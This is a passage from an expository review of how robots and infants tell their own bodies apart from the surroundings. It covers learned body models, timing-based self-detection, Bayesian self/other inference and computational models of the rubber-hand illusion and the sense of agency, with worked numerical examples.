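Blur, random black and white pixels, and sensor noise in the images also raised the body model's error, each to between three and five times its level on clean images. By the reported figures, that is worse than looking up the training image with the closest joint angles instead of using the model. Filters designed for each kind of noise brought the error back to nearly the clean level.

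Jacobian fields depend less on an outline, because training on pixel movement should give points that don't respond to the motors a Jacobian close to zero. Li and colleagues still cut the robot out of their images so that they could paste unrelated photographs behind and in front of it, and trained the network to make the same predictions as it would without them. To get the outline, they kept the points that moved more than a threshold and used a general-purpose segmentation program to turn these into an outline. Judging by the pictures, the network later made good predictions for a hand with a dozen objects around it. Cutting out the robot by its movement presumably worked because nothing else was moving during the recording.

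### Good pictures, wrong joints

Hu and colleagues measured their model's accuracy only by comparing predicted images with real ones, which they list as a limitation. Chen and Tan show how serious this limitation can be. Their self-model has explicit joint axes and represents the robot's appearance with many small coloured blobs, each attached to a rigid link. On a simulated seven-jointed arm, they compared two versions that differed only in the joint axes, which came from images in one version and from measured positions and orientations of the hand in the other.

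The two versions predicted images almost equally well, differing by 0.55 decibels on a standard measure of image similarity. But the version that got its axes from images misplaced the hand by 34.2 mm on average, compared with 2.5 mm for the other. When Chen and Tan changed the background from white to black, the less accurate version scored slightly better on image similarity.

The models' own calculations didn't reveal the problem either. For both versions, a solver found joint angles that would put the hand within about 0.03 mm of a target, according to that version's own geometry. When the simulated arm moved to those angles, it missed by an average of 2.3 mm with the better axes and 7.6 mm with the worse ones.

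To measure an axis, Chen and Tan move one joint at a time. The position and orientation of the hand, T, can be written as T(q) = A exp(ηq) B, where q is the joint's angle, η describes its axis, A covers everything between the measuring camera and the joint, and B covers everything from the joint to the hand. Comparing two angles gives

T(q₂) T(q₁)⁻¹ = A exp(η(q₂ − q₁)) A⁻¹.

Because B cancels out, the robot can locate the joint's axis without knowing the shape of the rest of the arm or how the marker is attached to the hand.

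On a real arm, this model predicted the hand's position better than the calibrated nominal model, but it did not reach targets more accurately. On the 12 targets that both models could solve, the self-model's median error was 6.0 mm and the nominal model's was 4.8 mm. With feedback from an external camera tracking the marker, the self-model's median error fell from 6.2 mm to 4.3 mm over the 14 targets it attempted.

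One of the simulated arm's links is nearly a plain cylinder that spins around its own length. It fills the same space and looks nearly the same after it turns, so images contain almost no evidence that it moved. Chen and Tan had to identify that link separately with an outline. Their method also starts from an outline of the whole robot in every image and a list of which joint connects to which. It learns the body's geometry more accurately than image fitting does but, like image fitting, relies on outlines to separate the robot from its surroundings.

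### The stick in the gripper

The space a robot's body fills is mostly the same as the set of points its motors move, except at the base, which fills space but doesn't move. A stick held in the robot's grip is harder to classify.

By the first criterion, the stick counts as part of the body if it is present during training, as Chen and colleagues' plastic stick was. Their stick stayed attached, but a robot can put down a stick it is gripping. Their network receives only joint angles, which can be the same whether or not the hand is holding something. A model trained with the stick would therefore keep predicting it after the robot had put it down, and a planner using that model would still choose paths that keep the missing stick clear of obstacles.

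By the second criterion, the held stick behaves like a longer forearm. In the two-link example, a 20 cm stick that continues the forearm has its tip at (30, 45). The tip moves by (−45, 30) cm per radian at the shoulder and (−45, 0) at the elbow, just as the end of a 45 cm forearm would. When the robot puts the stick down, the tip no longer moves with either joint. A Jacobian field could represent both situations because it takes the current image as input, but only if its training included sticks in and out of the hand. Li and colleagues trained theirs to ignore objects pasted over the robot, so it might well ignore a held stick too.

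The air-driven hand, attached to an industrial arm, took a tool out of a glass and pushed an apple with it. The controller steered points on the robot, so it did not need a model of the tool. But it could not have kept the tool's far end from hitting things, because that requires knowing what space the tool fills.

The apple moved when the motors did, so a test that counts everything the motors move as part of the body would include the apple. The formula gives some grounds for excluding it. Because δx is J times δu, reversing the command change reverses the predicted movement. A held stick moves back with the hand, but a pushed apple stays where it is, so no single Jacobian can describe the apple's movement in both directions.

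## Recognising oneself by the timing of one's movements

A pushed apple also differs from a hand in its timing. The hand stops when the motors stop, but the apple may roll on. Timing is an easy clue to use, because a robot only has to notice when something moves and compare that with when its own motors ran. By this test, the self is whatever moves when the agent commands movement and rests when it doesn't. Psychologists proposed that babies recognise themselves this way before roboticists tried the idea.

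### Infants and their own legs

In *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, Bahrick and Watson (1985) sat each of 20 five-month-old infants in front of two televisions for four minutes. One screen showed the infant's own legs live, and the other showed a recording of another baby's legs. Every baby wore the same yellow booties, and each recording was the live picture from the previous baby's session, so on average both screens showed the same amount of kicking. The infants spent 65% of their looking time on the other baby's legs, where 50% would mean no preference.

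The infants might have glanced down and compared the screen with their own legs, so in a second experiment a large bib hid their legs. The figure was 66%. They might also have known what their own legs looked like, so a third experiment replaced the other baby with a recording of the same infant, in the same clothes, from a few minutes earlier. The figure was 69%, and 18 of the 20 infants preferred the recording. The main remaining difference was that the live legs moved when the infant felt its own legs move. The infants had already watched their legs live while the recording was being made and may have grown bored with the live picture, but they still had to tell the two screens apart to be bored with only one.

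Three-month-olds showed no overall preference, spending an average of 47% of their time on the other baby's legs. Individually, though, 14 of the 29 spent less than 40% of their time on them and 12 spent more than 60%. Bahrick and Watson suggest that babies of this age are shifting their interest from their own movements to other people, but they acknowledge that a habit of looking to one side could produce the same split.

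John Watson explained such results by arguing that only the body is perfectly contingent on the infant's actions. An infant who kicks sees the leg move every time, at the same moment and with the same force. A mobile that the infant bats swings with its own rhythm, and a mother responds to a smile in her own way. Watson proposed that perfect contingency indicates the infant's own body, imperfect contingency indicates something outside it, and events unrelated to the infant's actions are ambiguous. According to Beier and Carey (2013), he also thought that from about four months infants prefer high but imperfect contingency, which draws them towards people.

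Watson's chapter *Detection of self* (1994) covers only the momentary detection of what is and isn't oneself, not a lasting concept of oneself. Bahrick and Watson similarly caution that their experiments can't rule out that an infant detects the match between felt and seen kicking without taking the legs on the screen to be its own.

### A learned window of delay

A robot's arm always moves some time after the command, so the robot has to learn how long its delay is. In 2004, Michel, Gold and Scassellati had a robot learn its delay and then pick out the pixels that moved at the right time. Stoytchev (2011) reports in *Self-detection in robots* that this robot's delay averaged 0.5 seconds. The robot also identified its hand in a mirror.

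*Learning About the Self and Others Through Contingency* (Gold and Scassellati, 2005) describes the procedure on Nico, a humanoid torso with the proportions of a one-year-old. Nico moves its arm at random and measures the delay between each command and the new movement its camera detects. It discards the most extreme 5% of these delays and uses the range of the rest as its window. After about 20 measurements the window hardly changed. The average delay was about 600 milliseconds, and the window was almost 400 milliseconds wide. From then on, Nico labelled as "self" anything that began to move within the window after a command.

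Nico's time window is wide enough that it can mistake another person's movements for its own. When a volunteer shook her hand as soon as Nico moved, Nico labelled some part of her hand as itself in 15 of 44 trials. Nico also labelled only parts that were moving at the time. Turning its head would cause a worse error, because everything in view would shift in time with the command. Gold and Scassellati note that the robot could avoid this if it knew in advance which motors move its viewpoint.

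They also suggest using the length of the delay to judge what caused a response. A nearly immediate response probably comes from the robot's own body. A later one, or one that continues after the robot has stopped, may be a physical effect such as a dropped ball falling, and a still later one may come from a person.

### Two scores for each marker

Stoytchev treated learning the delay and using it as separate steps. His robot was an arm with three moving joints, six coloured markers along its length, and a camera on a tripod. It made 500 random movements (known as motor babbling), about one every five seconds. Whenever a marker began to move, the program measured the time since the last command and added it to a histogram with bins a thirtieth of a second wide. It then dropped every bin less than half as tall as the highest one and averaged the rest to estimate the delay.

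With the robot alone, two runs of about 45 minutes gave estimated delays of 1.03 and 1.04 seconds, which are long because the arm's controller was slow. Stoytchev then added a second arm by pasting reversed footage of the same robot into the video. Its movements were unrelated to the first robot's commands, so they spread almost evenly over the histogram without moving the peak, and the estimate was again 1.03 seconds.

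To classify a marker, the program accepts delays within 25% of the learned one, a margin that Stoytchev took from research on how animals judge durations. For a delay of 1.035 seconds, the window runs from 0.776 to 1.294 seconds. Because one well-timed movement could be luck, the program keeps two running scores for each marker:

command score = well-timed movements ÷ commands

movement score = well-timed movements ÷ all of the marker's movements

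The marker counts as "self" only if both scores are above 0.75. A flag in the background that twitches twice a second will nearly always twitch inside the window, so its command score will be close to 1. But only about one in ten of its twitches will fall inside the window, so its movement score will be about 0.1 and the program will reject it.

The command score caused trouble for the robot's own shoulder. The three joints can move in seven combinations, and only four of these move the shoulder markers, which therefore scored about 4/7, or 0.57. Stoytchev's solution was to calculate the command score separately for each combination and keep the highest. The program then classified all 12 markers correctly in each of three tests:

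| Also in view | Lowest score of the robot's own markers | Highest score of the other markers |
|---|---|---|
| Second arm, moving independently | 0.905 | 0.226 |
| Six markers on the wall | 0.840 | 0.185 |
| Second arm, imitating the first 0.66 s later | 0.905 | 0.059 |

In another test, a television in the scene showed the arm live from a second camera. Some markers were often outside the television picture, so the program had to ignore commands during which a marker was mostly out of view. It then classified five of the six markers on the screen as "self". The sixth had a movement score of only 0.64 because its colour on the screen was close to the wall's. Stoytchev counts this as a success, since a robot could use such an image to guide its reaching. But a planner that used the "self" label to locate the robot's body would get the wrong position.

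The imitator was the easiest to reject because its movements came about 1.7 seconds after each command, well outside the window. It caused a problem only when it was in view while the robot was learning its own delay. The histogram then had two peaks, near 1.0 and 1.7 seconds, and the program chose a delay of 1.36 seconds, which matched neither arm. A 25% margin around that value would run from 1.02 to 1.70 seconds and include only part of each peak.

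Stoytchev could have made the program choose the earlier peak. He didn't, because animals that learn from two different delays also settle on the average, and because no human or animal ever meets a creature that mimics it continuously. This is a reasonable defence of the method as a model of animals, but a weaker one for robots, because factories build them in identical batches and one computer can send the same commands to several of them.

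### Three explanations for each object

Stoytchev's method counts a movement fully if it falls inside the time window and not at all if it falls outside. In *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"* (Gold and Scassellati, 2007), the robot Nico compares three explanations for each object it sees. About nine times a second, it records whether the object is moving (m) or still (¬m), and whether its own motors are active (φ) or idle (¬φ).

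The first explanation is that the object is inanimate and appears to move only because of camera noise or because somebody dropped it. Such movement occurs with a fixed probability P(r) at each step, whatever the robot's motors are doing. The likelihood of this explanation is the probability of everything seen so far if the object is inanimate, which is the product of P(r) for every step with movement and 1 − P(r) for every step without.

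If the object is the robot itself, its movement depends on the motors. Two numbers describe this: P(m|φ), the chance of seeing movement when the motors are active, and P(m|¬φ), the chance when they are idle. The likelihood is again a product over steps,

L(self) = Π P(M_t | Φ_t),

where M_t is what the camera showed at step t and Φ_t is what the motors were doing. A step on which the object moved while the motors were active contributes P(m|φ), and one on which it stayed still contributes 1 − P(m|φ).

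The last explanation is that the object is another animate being. Nico assumes that a person's movements relate to their "motors" just as its own do, so it uses the same two numbers. But it can't observe the person's motors, and has to keep a running estimate of whether they are active. The probability of the next observation is

Σ_Φ′ P(M_{t+1} | Φ′) Σ_Φ P(Φ′ | Φ) P(Φ),

where P(Φ) is the current estimate of the person's motor state and P(Φ′ | Φ) is the chance of passing from one state to another between steps. Nico takes these chances from how often its own motors start and stop. The person's real habits will differ, but Gold and Scassellati argue that the rough fact that moving things tend to keep moving applies to both.

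Nico compares the explanations by multiplying the likelihood of each by its prior probability (0.8 for inanimate and 0.1 for each of the others) and scaling the results to add up to 1.

### Four minutes of learning

Nico learns P(r), P(m|φ) and P(m|¬φ) by watching. All three started at 0.5, a deliberately implausible value that treats movement as equally likely whether or not the motors are active. To update P(m|φ), the robot works out how often objects moved while its motors were active, and counts each object in proportion to how probable it currently thinks it is that the object is itself:

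P(m|φ) = Σ P(self) · M · Φ ÷ Σ P(self) · Φ.

The sums run over all objects and steps. M is 1 when there is movement and 0 otherwise, and Φ is 1 when there is motor activity and 0 otherwise. The other two numbers have similar formulas.

The robot can learn the numbers and recognise itself at the same time, even though each depends on the other, because it doesn't need to be right at first. At the start every object counts equally, and because one of them is the arm, movement is slightly more common in the pooled data when the motors are active. That small difference makes the arm fit "self" a little better than anything else, so the arm counts for more in the next update and the difference grows.

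Gold and Scassellati gave Nico four minutes to watch its arm, with no mirror, while light fittings and students in the corridor provided distractions. In 20 runs, each from scratch, P(m|φ) reached about 0.73, P(m|¬φ) about 0.11 and P(r) about 0.020. Contingency was far from perfect even for Nico's own arm, because its motors took a moment to reach a visible speed and the vision software often lost track of the arm.

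They then stopped the learning and put Nico in front of a mirror. In all 20 runs, it classified its reflection as "self" after one complete arm movement. It also classified Gold as an animate other every time, over two minutes in which he sat nearly still, drank from a bottle and juggled. Gold and Scassellati conclude that recognising one's mirror image doesn't require any understanding of other minds. They grant that Nico did not take the full mirror test, which checks whether the subject notices a mark on its own face and which human infants don't pass until they are nearly two.

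### A worked example

Suppose an object moves on three steps when the robot's motors are active and rests on three steps when they are idle. To keep the arithmetic short, treat the other being's motor state as a coin flip at each step. The chance that another being moves is then 0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.42, and the chance that it rests is 0.58. Each kind of step has these probabilities:

| Object and robot's motors | Inanimate | Self | Other |
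|---|---|---|---|
| Moves, motors active | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Rests, motors idle | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| Rests, motors active | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Moves, motors idle | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.42 |

Multiplying the prior by the probabilities of the six steps gives

- inanimate: 0.8 × 0.02³ × 0.98³ ≈ 0.000006
- self: 0.1 × 0.73³ × 0.89³ ≈ 0.0274
- other: 0.1 × 0.42³ × 0.58³ ≈ 0.0014

The total is about 0.0289, so P(self) = 0.0274 ÷ 0.0289, or about 0.95. Almost all the remaining probability goes to "other". The high prior for "inanimate" makes no difference, because something that moves on 2% of steps is very unlikely to move three times.

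If the object then moves during a step when the motors are idle, P(self) falls from 0.95 to 0.83. A second such step lowers it to 0.57 and a third to 0.25. P(self) falls more slowly if the object instead stays still while the motors are active, to 0.90 after one step, 0.80 after two and 0.65 after three. Movement with idle motors is stronger evidence against "self" because the robot rarely sees its arm move when the motors are idle, whereas it often fails to see its arm move when they are active.

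Treating another being's movement as a coin flip exaggerates the evidence from long movements. Nico's sweeps lasted about a second, or nine steps, so its motors had about a one in nine chance of stopping at each step. Once Nico assigns a high probability to another being moving, it gives about a 0.66 probability of seeing movement on the next step, compared with 0.73 for itself. Most of the evidence therefore comes from whether the object starts and stops when the motors do.

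### The perfect imitator

Suppose the object is instead an identical robot that copies the first one a step late. It rests on the first active step, moves on the next two and on the first idle step, and then rests. It has moved three times and rested three times, as before, but two of the steps are mismatches, so P(self) is 0.46 instead of 0.95. If the same six steps repeat, P(self) soon approaches 1 for the robot's own arm and gradually falls for the imitator.

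If the imitator isn't late, its movements match those of the robot's own arm at every step. The calculation uses only an object's movements and the robot's motor activity, so the likelihoods and the answer, 0.95, are the same for the imitator and the arm. Watching for longer doesn't help, because each further step adds the same evidence to both. Nico judges each object separately, so it can classify both as "self". That is why it could recognise its arm in a mirror, where the reflection is a perfect imitator.

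Stoytchev's method fails at the same point, because its two scores are frequencies and a perfect imitator would get the same scores as the robot's arm. He argues that the scores capture cause and effect, not just correlation. Even if they did, they wouldn't distinguish the arm from the imitator, because the robot's commands cause the imitator's movements too.

An imperfect imitator can still pass as the robot's body if its timing falls within the robot's tolerance. Stoytchev's window ends 0.26 seconds after the expected moment, so an imitator with a shorter lag would pass. Narrowing the window would exclude slower imitators, but it would also start to reject the robot's own arm, because the arm's timing varies.

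Moving at irregular intervals helps a robot tell itself apart from an imitator that relies on watching it. The robot Nico and Stoytchev's robot arm each moved about every five seconds, so an imitator could learn the rhythm and move at the same time. If the robot moves at unpredictable moments, the imitator can't start until it has seen the movement. A copy of Stoytchev's arm would then lag by about a second, because its controller is just as slow, and its movements would fall far outside the window.

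Irregular timing doesn't help if the other machine receives the same commands at the same moment. Two arms wired to one controller would move together however random the commands were. So would two robots running the same program with the same sequence of random numbers.

A signal that only the robot's own body can produce, such as the touch signal Stoytchev mentions, could separate these cases. When a robot touches its own arm, it feels the contact in both the hand and the arm, but when it touches an object or somebody touches it, it feels the contact in only one place. A robot could reach for each candidate arm in turn and see which one gives a double touch. Lanillos, Dean-Leon and Cheng, in *Yielding self-perception in robots through sensorimotor contingencies*, combine touch with vision and joint readings to let a humanoid distinguish sources inside its body from sources outside it.

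Even double touch can fail when a robot meets an exact twin. Suppose two identical robots face each other and each reaches with its right hand for the other's left arm. Each feels contact on its right hand and left arm at the same moment, just as if it had touched itself. To tell the difference, a robot would have to check whether its joint angles put its right hand near its left arm, so it would need to know where its limbs are as well as when they move.

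## Body ownership as inference: the rubber-hand illusion in people and robots

Double touch works as a clue because two sensations that begin at the same moment usually come from one body. An experimenter can produce the same coincidence in people with a fake hand. In 1998, the psychologists Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen seated ten people with their left arm behind a screen and had them look at a life-sized rubber left hand on the table. For ten minutes, the experimenters stroked the rubber hand and the hidden hand with two small paintbrushes, as close to simultaneously as they could. Participants reported that they seemed to feel the brush they saw, as if the rubber hand had sensed it. In their own written descriptions, eight of the ten referred to the rubber hand as theirs.

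A second experiment tested whether the illusion changes where people feel their hand is. Before and after the stroking, participants closed their eyes and slid their right index finger along a straight edge under the table until it seemed level with their left index finger. Those who had felt simultaneous strokes reported the illusion for 42% of the session on average, and their reaches ended 23 mm closer to the rubber hand than before, a shift researchers call proprioceptive drift. A control group, whose two brushes were slightly out of time, reported the illusion for 7% of the session, and its reaches shifted 13 mm away from the rubber hand. Botvinick and Cohen concluded that a match between the senses can be enough for a person to perceive an object as part of their body.

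### How much of it is suggestion

The evidence for the illusion consists of what participants say and where they point, and factors other than perception may influence both. A participant may work out what the experimenter expects and supply it, perhaps unintentionally, which psychologists call a demand effect. Some people also have vivid experiences simply because a situation suggests them. A group at the University of Sussex has argued that these effects may account for much of the illusion. The group's post *What's up with the rubber hand illusion?* (NeuroBanter, 2020) addresses both questionnaire answers and drift in where participants point.

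The out-of-time control doesn't settle the dispute, because participants may guess that mistimed strokes aren't supposed to work. A stronger test would vary something whose effect on the illusion is hard to guess, and some of the experiments below come closer to that than others. Robot experiments can't settle the dispute either. Robots don't try to meet an experimenter's expectations, so if one mislocates its hand, the error is evidence that a given calculation can produce drift, but not that the same calculation causes drift in people.

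### One cause or two

Samad, Chung and Shams (2015), in *Perception of Body Ownership Is Driven by Bayesian Sensory Inference*, treat the illusion as a guess about how many objects produced the sensations. If there is one cause (C = 1), a single hand produced the sight of the hand, the touch and the felt position. If there are two (C = 2), the rubber hand produced the sight, and the hidden hand produced the touch and the felt position. Writing s for all the signals together, the probability of a single cause is

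P(C=1 | s) = p(s | C=1) P(C=1) ÷ [ p(s | C=1) P(C=1) + p(s | C=2) (1 − P(C=1)) ].

P(C=1) is the probability of a single cause before any signals arrive, which Samad and colleagues set to 0.5. A single cause becomes more probable when the seen and felt positions are close together and the seen and felt strokes happen at the same time.

The model then estimates where the hidden hand is by averaging two answers, weighted by how probable each explanation is:

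x̂ = P(C=1 | s) · x̂₁ + (1 − P(C=1 | s)) · x̂₂.

If there are two causes, the rubber hand says nothing about the real one, so x̂₂ is just the felt position x_p. If there is one cause, both signals are about the same hand, and the best estimate combines them:

x̂₁ = (x_v/σ_v² + x_p/σ_p²) ÷ (1/σ_v² + 1/σ_p²).

Here x_v is the seen position, and σ_v and σ_p are the standard deviations of the errors in seeing and feeling. A signal's precision is 1/σ², and the more precise signal has more influence on the estimate. Both answers leave out any prior belief about where hands usually are, which Samad and colleagues made so broad that it barely affects the position estimates.

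Suppose the real hand is at 0 cm and the rubber hand at 15 cm, with a visual spread of 1 cm and a felt-position spread of 3 cm. The precisions are 1 and 1/9, so x̂₁ = 15 ÷ (1 + 1/9) = 13.5 cm. If a person fused the two signals completely, they would feel the hidden hand 13.5 cm from its real position and 1.5 cm from the rubber hand.

The model fuses the signals only to the extent that it infers a single cause. A gap of 15 cm is nearly five times the combined spread of the two position signals (about 3.2 cm). If an unrelated rubber hand could be anywhere along a metre of table, the positions alone favour two causes by about 6,000 to 1. Samad and colleagues give the timing of sight and touch a spread of 20 milliseconds each. If unrelated strokes could fall anywhere within two seconds of each other, simultaneous seen and felt strokes favour a single cause by about 28 to 1. If each stroke counts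 as separate evidence, the probability of a single cause is about 0.79 after three strokes and 0.99 after four. The published model compares only one pair of times, and counting every stroke separately exaggerates the evidence because an experimenter strokes in a regular rhythm. The calculation still shows why timing can outweigh a large gap in space. With a lag of half a second, the timing evidence also points to two causes.

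If the probability of a single cause is 0.79, the estimated position is 0.79 × 13.5, or 10.6 cm from the real hand. Measured drift is much smaller, at 2.3 cm in Botvinick and Cohen's experiment and 1.5 cm in a later one with the hands 15 cm apart. For the model to produce a drift of 1.5 cm, the probability of a single cause would have to be about 0.11, which would mean that the rubber hand is probably not the person's own.

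This mismatch is less damaging to the model than it looks, because the experimenters cover the rubber hand before they ask where the real one is. At that point there is no seen position to combine with the felt one. Samad and colleagues regard drift as recalibration, a lasting adjustment of the felt position after it has conflicted with vision, which could be much smaller than the shift during the illusion. The size of the drift is therefore a weak test of the model.

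### The illusion without the brush

A better test is the prediction that the illusion should occur without stroking if the felt position of the real hand is imprecise enough and the rubber hand is close enough. Position alone should then favour a single cause for what the person sees and feels. Most researchers at the time would have rejected this prediction. Samad and colleagues showed 63 people a rubber hand and asked them, before any brush had touched them, whether it felt like their own. On a scale from −3 to 3, 73% gave a positive answer, and the median was 2.

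The participants then received simultaneous strokes, mistimed strokes or none, and a further group never saw a rubber hand. Drift was largest after simultaneous strokes, and smaller but still detectable after mistimed strokes or no strokes. There was no reliable drift without a rubber hand. Under the model, mistimed strokes should have been strong evidence for two hands, but the fall in ownership ratings among people who received them was not significant. Samad and colleagues suggest that these strokes may have preserved the impression of a single cause because they were still perfectly correlated, one always following the other.

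In a second experiment with 51 people, the team measured skin conductance, which rises with arousal, while an experimenter pretended to cut the rubber hand with scissors. Conductance rose more when the hand lay in a natural position than when it hung from a shelf about a metre away or when there was no hand. This response is harder to fake than a rating, though a person who vividly imagines owning the hand might react in the same way. The ratings are clearly open to the Sussex group's objection, since the question nearly states the expected answer.

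Samad and colleagues' simulation used spreads of 1 mm for vision and 15 mm for felt position, with the hands 16 cm apart. By their formula, a gap more than ten times the larger spread is such strong evidence for two hands that only an implausibly broad prior over hand positions would outweigh it. The simulation still inferred a single cause, even without stroking, so the result seems to depend on the width of that prior, which the paper gives only as "large numbers".

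*Uncertainty-based inference of a common cause for body ownership* (2022) supports the general idea with a cleaner method. A robot tapped the rubber hand before, after or at the same time as the participant's hidden hand. Augmented-reality glasses added visual noise on some trials, and after each trial participants said whether the rubber hand had felt like theirs. A model that took the amount of noise into account predicted their answers better than one with a fixed cut-off for mistiming. Participants might guess that mistimed taps should weaken the illusion, but they would be less likely to guess how visual noise should change that effect.

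### Correcting the estimate a little at a time

Predictive coding is the theory that perception works by continually reducing prediction error. On this account, the illusion involves no explicit choice between one hand and two. The system holds a single estimate x̂ of the body's position and keeps adjusting it. Hinz, Lanillos and colleagues (2018), in *Drifting perceptual patterns suggest prediction errors fusion rather than hypothesis selection*, use an update that amounts to

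dx̂/dt = Σᵢ gᵢ′(x̂) · (sᵢ − gᵢ(x̂)) / σᵢ² − (x̂ − μ) / σ_μ².

For each sensor i, the function gᵢ(x̂) predicts the reading from the estimated position x̂, and sᵢ is the actual reading. Dividing the prediction error, sᵢ − gᵢ(x̂), by the variance of the sensor's errors, σᵢ², gives precise sensors more influence. The factor gᵢ′(x̂) converts the error into a change of position. The last term pulls the estimate towards a prior belief μ about the body's position, and μ gradually follows the estimate. Unlike the forward model described earlier, gᵢ takes only a posture as input, not a motor command.

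The example with the hands 15 cm apart can be worked through without the prior, with each update changing the estimate by a tenth of the total weighted error. The estimate starts at 0. The felt position agrees with it, but the seen hand gives an error of 15 cm, so the estimate moves to 1.5 cm. The visual error is now 13.5 cm, and the felt position gives a small weighted error in the other direction, −1.5/9. The next two estimates are 2.8 cm and 4.0 cm. After 20 updates the estimate is 12.2 cm, and it eventually settles at 13.5 cm, where the two weighted errors cancel out.

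That is the same answer as complete fusion, so predictive coding also has trouble explaining small drifts. One possible explanation is that the process stops before it finishes. Earlier studies that Hinz and colleagues cite found that the illusion typically begins after 11 to 23 seconds of stroking, while drift grows quickly during the first minute and keeps growing for the next four. Another is that the sight of the rubber hand influences the estimate much less than its precision would justify. For the estimate to settle at 1.5 cm, the visual signal would need to be weighted as if it had a spread of 9 cm instead of 1 cm.

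Hinz and colleagues limit this influence by letting the rubber hand act on the estimate only through touch. The visuo-tactile term has the form

s_t · exp(−b₁d²) · exp(−b₂δ²),

where s_t is 1 while the skin registers a touch, d is the distance between the predicted position of the hand and the place where the camera sees the touching, and δ is the lag between the seen and felt touch. They set b₂ to 25. If the lag is in seconds, a tenth of a second reduces the last factor to 0.78, and half a second reduces it to 0.002.

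This term works much like the probability of a single cause, since it reduces the rubber hand's influence when the positions or timing don't match. But the causal-inference model calculates that influence from the reliability of the signals, whereas Hinz and colleagues wrote the term by hand and tuned it. Their title contrasts fusing errors with selecting a hypothesis, but this contrast applies only to models that pick the more probable hypothesis and ignore the other. Samad and colleagues' model averages its two hypotheses and can also produce partial drift.

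The models differ more in their outputs. Causal inference gives a probability that the visible hand is one's own, so it is relevant to ownership. The predictive-coding update gives only a position, and Hinz and colleagues grant that it might explain drift without explaining the feeling of ownership.

Their human data suggest that the two do come apart. They tested 20 people with the rubber hand at six distances from the real one:

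| Distance between the hands | Average drift towards the rubber hand |
|---|---|
| 15 cm | 14.9 mm |
| 20 cm | 12.8 mm |
| 25 cm | 13.2 mm |
| 30 cm | 4.4 mm |
| 35 cm | 7.8 mm |
| 40 cm | 5.5 mm |

Drift varied widely between individuals (the standard deviation at 15 cm was 27 mm), and it was not reliable at any single distance after correction for multiple tests. Over the three nearest distances together, it was clearly above zero. The questionnaire-based illusion score hardly changed with distance and did not correlate with drift, whereas Samad and colleagues had found a moderate correlation (0.38) between drift and ownership ratings. On average, Hinz and colleagues' participants slightly disagreed that the rubber hand felt like their own, and they agreed more with the control statement that the two hands seemed to lie closer together.

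### Robots that misplace their hands

Hinz and colleagues ran the same update on a robot, TOMM, using one of its arms, a camera on its head and 117 artificial skin cells on its forearm. The robot learned from 46 examples to predict where its hand would appear in the camera image. The researchers deliberately gave it a wrong starting estimate of its posture, which converged on the correct one within about five seconds. The experimenter then touched a fake arm and the hidden real one at the same time. The estimated position of the real hand drifted sideways towards the fake arm, but not when the fake arm was far away, much as it had with people.

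The team tuned the touch term on the human data, so the resemblance shows only that the rule can fit the human pattern. The model does predict a much larger drift at 10 cm, but the team's apparatus couldn't test this in people.

The robot was susceptible to the illusion partly because the researchers added noise to its joint readings. In the 15 cm example, if a robot's joint readings located its hand to within 1 mm, its estimate of the hand's position would drift by only about 1.5 mm, even if it fully accepted the rubber hand as its own. The illusion is a side effect of combining signals sensibly when one of them is poor. Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020) later used the same general approach to help a robot recognise itself in a mirror.

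Zhao, Lu and Zeng (2023), in *Brain-inspired bodily self-perception model for robot rubber hand illusion*, used movement instead of brush strokes, so their iCub didn't need touch sensors. A tablet hid the robot's hand from its eye camera and displayed a live picture of the hand, rotated by up to 45°. The robot then tried to point at a target. If it relied only on vision, it would miss by the full angle of the rotation, and if it relied only on its joint readings, it would not miss at all.

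With the picture rotated by 12°, the robot's drift was also 12°, so it followed the picture completely. The drift was 24° at a rotation of 30° and zero at 45°, whereas a rule that always fused the signals would have kept following the picture. The robot's controller was a network of simulated spiking neurons, with layers that stood for brain areas, trained by having the robot watch its own hand make random movements. The controller behaved roughly as if it were using a formula to decide whether the signals had one cause or two, though nobody had given it such a formula.

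In simulation, the team varied what the network received. A picture of a similar but different hand produced less drift, and none beyond 21°, while a picture of a completely different hand produced none. Delaying the picture by 100 milliseconds reduced the drift, and delaying it by 500 milliseconds eliminated it. Making the network's sense of joint position less precise widened the range of angles over which the illusion occurred, as both mathematical models would predict. The team says that the robot didn't consider the hand its own in the cases without drift, but this is their interpretation, because the network's output was a pointing direction.

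Pitti, Pugach and colleagues (2017), in *Spatio-Temporal Tolerance of Visuo-Tactile Illusions in Artificial Skin by Recurrent Neural Network*, studied the timing of touch and sight without a robot hand. An experimenter slid a small metal weight over a pressure-sensitive sheet for five minutes while a camera filmed it. One network learned which touches and sights occur together, and a second, recurrent network also received its own recent activity as input, which gave it a short memory. The researchers then delayed the video. The first network's responses degraded at delays of less than 50 milliseconds, while the recurrent network's degraded less until about 150 milliseconds. Beyond that, the two behaved similarly.

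In people, a delay of 200 to 300 milliseconds between sight and touch disrupts the illusion. Pitti and colleagues regard their limit as close to this, but they chose the length of the recurrent network's memory, 50 milliseconds, and a different choice might have produced a different limit. Their most useful suggestion for a robot is to compare the two networks' responses. If both respond strongly, the sight and touch almost certainly belong together. If only the recurrent network does, the match may be an illusion.

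### Whose movement was it?

The person in the original illusion never moves. They come to feel that they own the rubber hand without doing anything, so neither model so far has anything to say about agency. The standard account of agency is the comparator model, which engineers and neuroscientists first developed to explain how movement is controlled. Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025), in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, describe its steps:

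1. The agent has a goal, such as turning on a light.
2. An inverse model works out a motor command that should achieve it.
3. The command goes to the muscles, and an efference copy goes to a forward model, which predicts the resulting sensations.
4. The agent compares the prediction with the sensations that arrive. A close match produces a sense of agency, and a larger prediction error weakens it.

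The comparator explains how a robot can have ownership without agency when somebody moves its unpowered arm. The camera and encoder readings still match, which favours a single cause. But without a command the forward model predicts no movement, so the comparator attributes the movement to something else. Carruthers (2010), in *The case for the comparator model*, defends the model by arguing that when an outside force moves the body, there is either no prediction or a different one.

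Touch provides evidence that people make such predictions. A tap people give their own finger feels weaker than an identical tap from a machine, apparently because the brain has predicted it. In *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch* (Kilteni, Houborg and Ehrsson, 2019), 30 people tapped a sensor with their right index finger, which made a device tap their left one. At first the tap on the left finger felt weaker only if it came immediately. After 500 taps delayed by 100 milliseconds, an immediate tap felt stronger than before and a delayed one felt weaker, though neither then felt reliably weaker than a tap that came when they had not moved.

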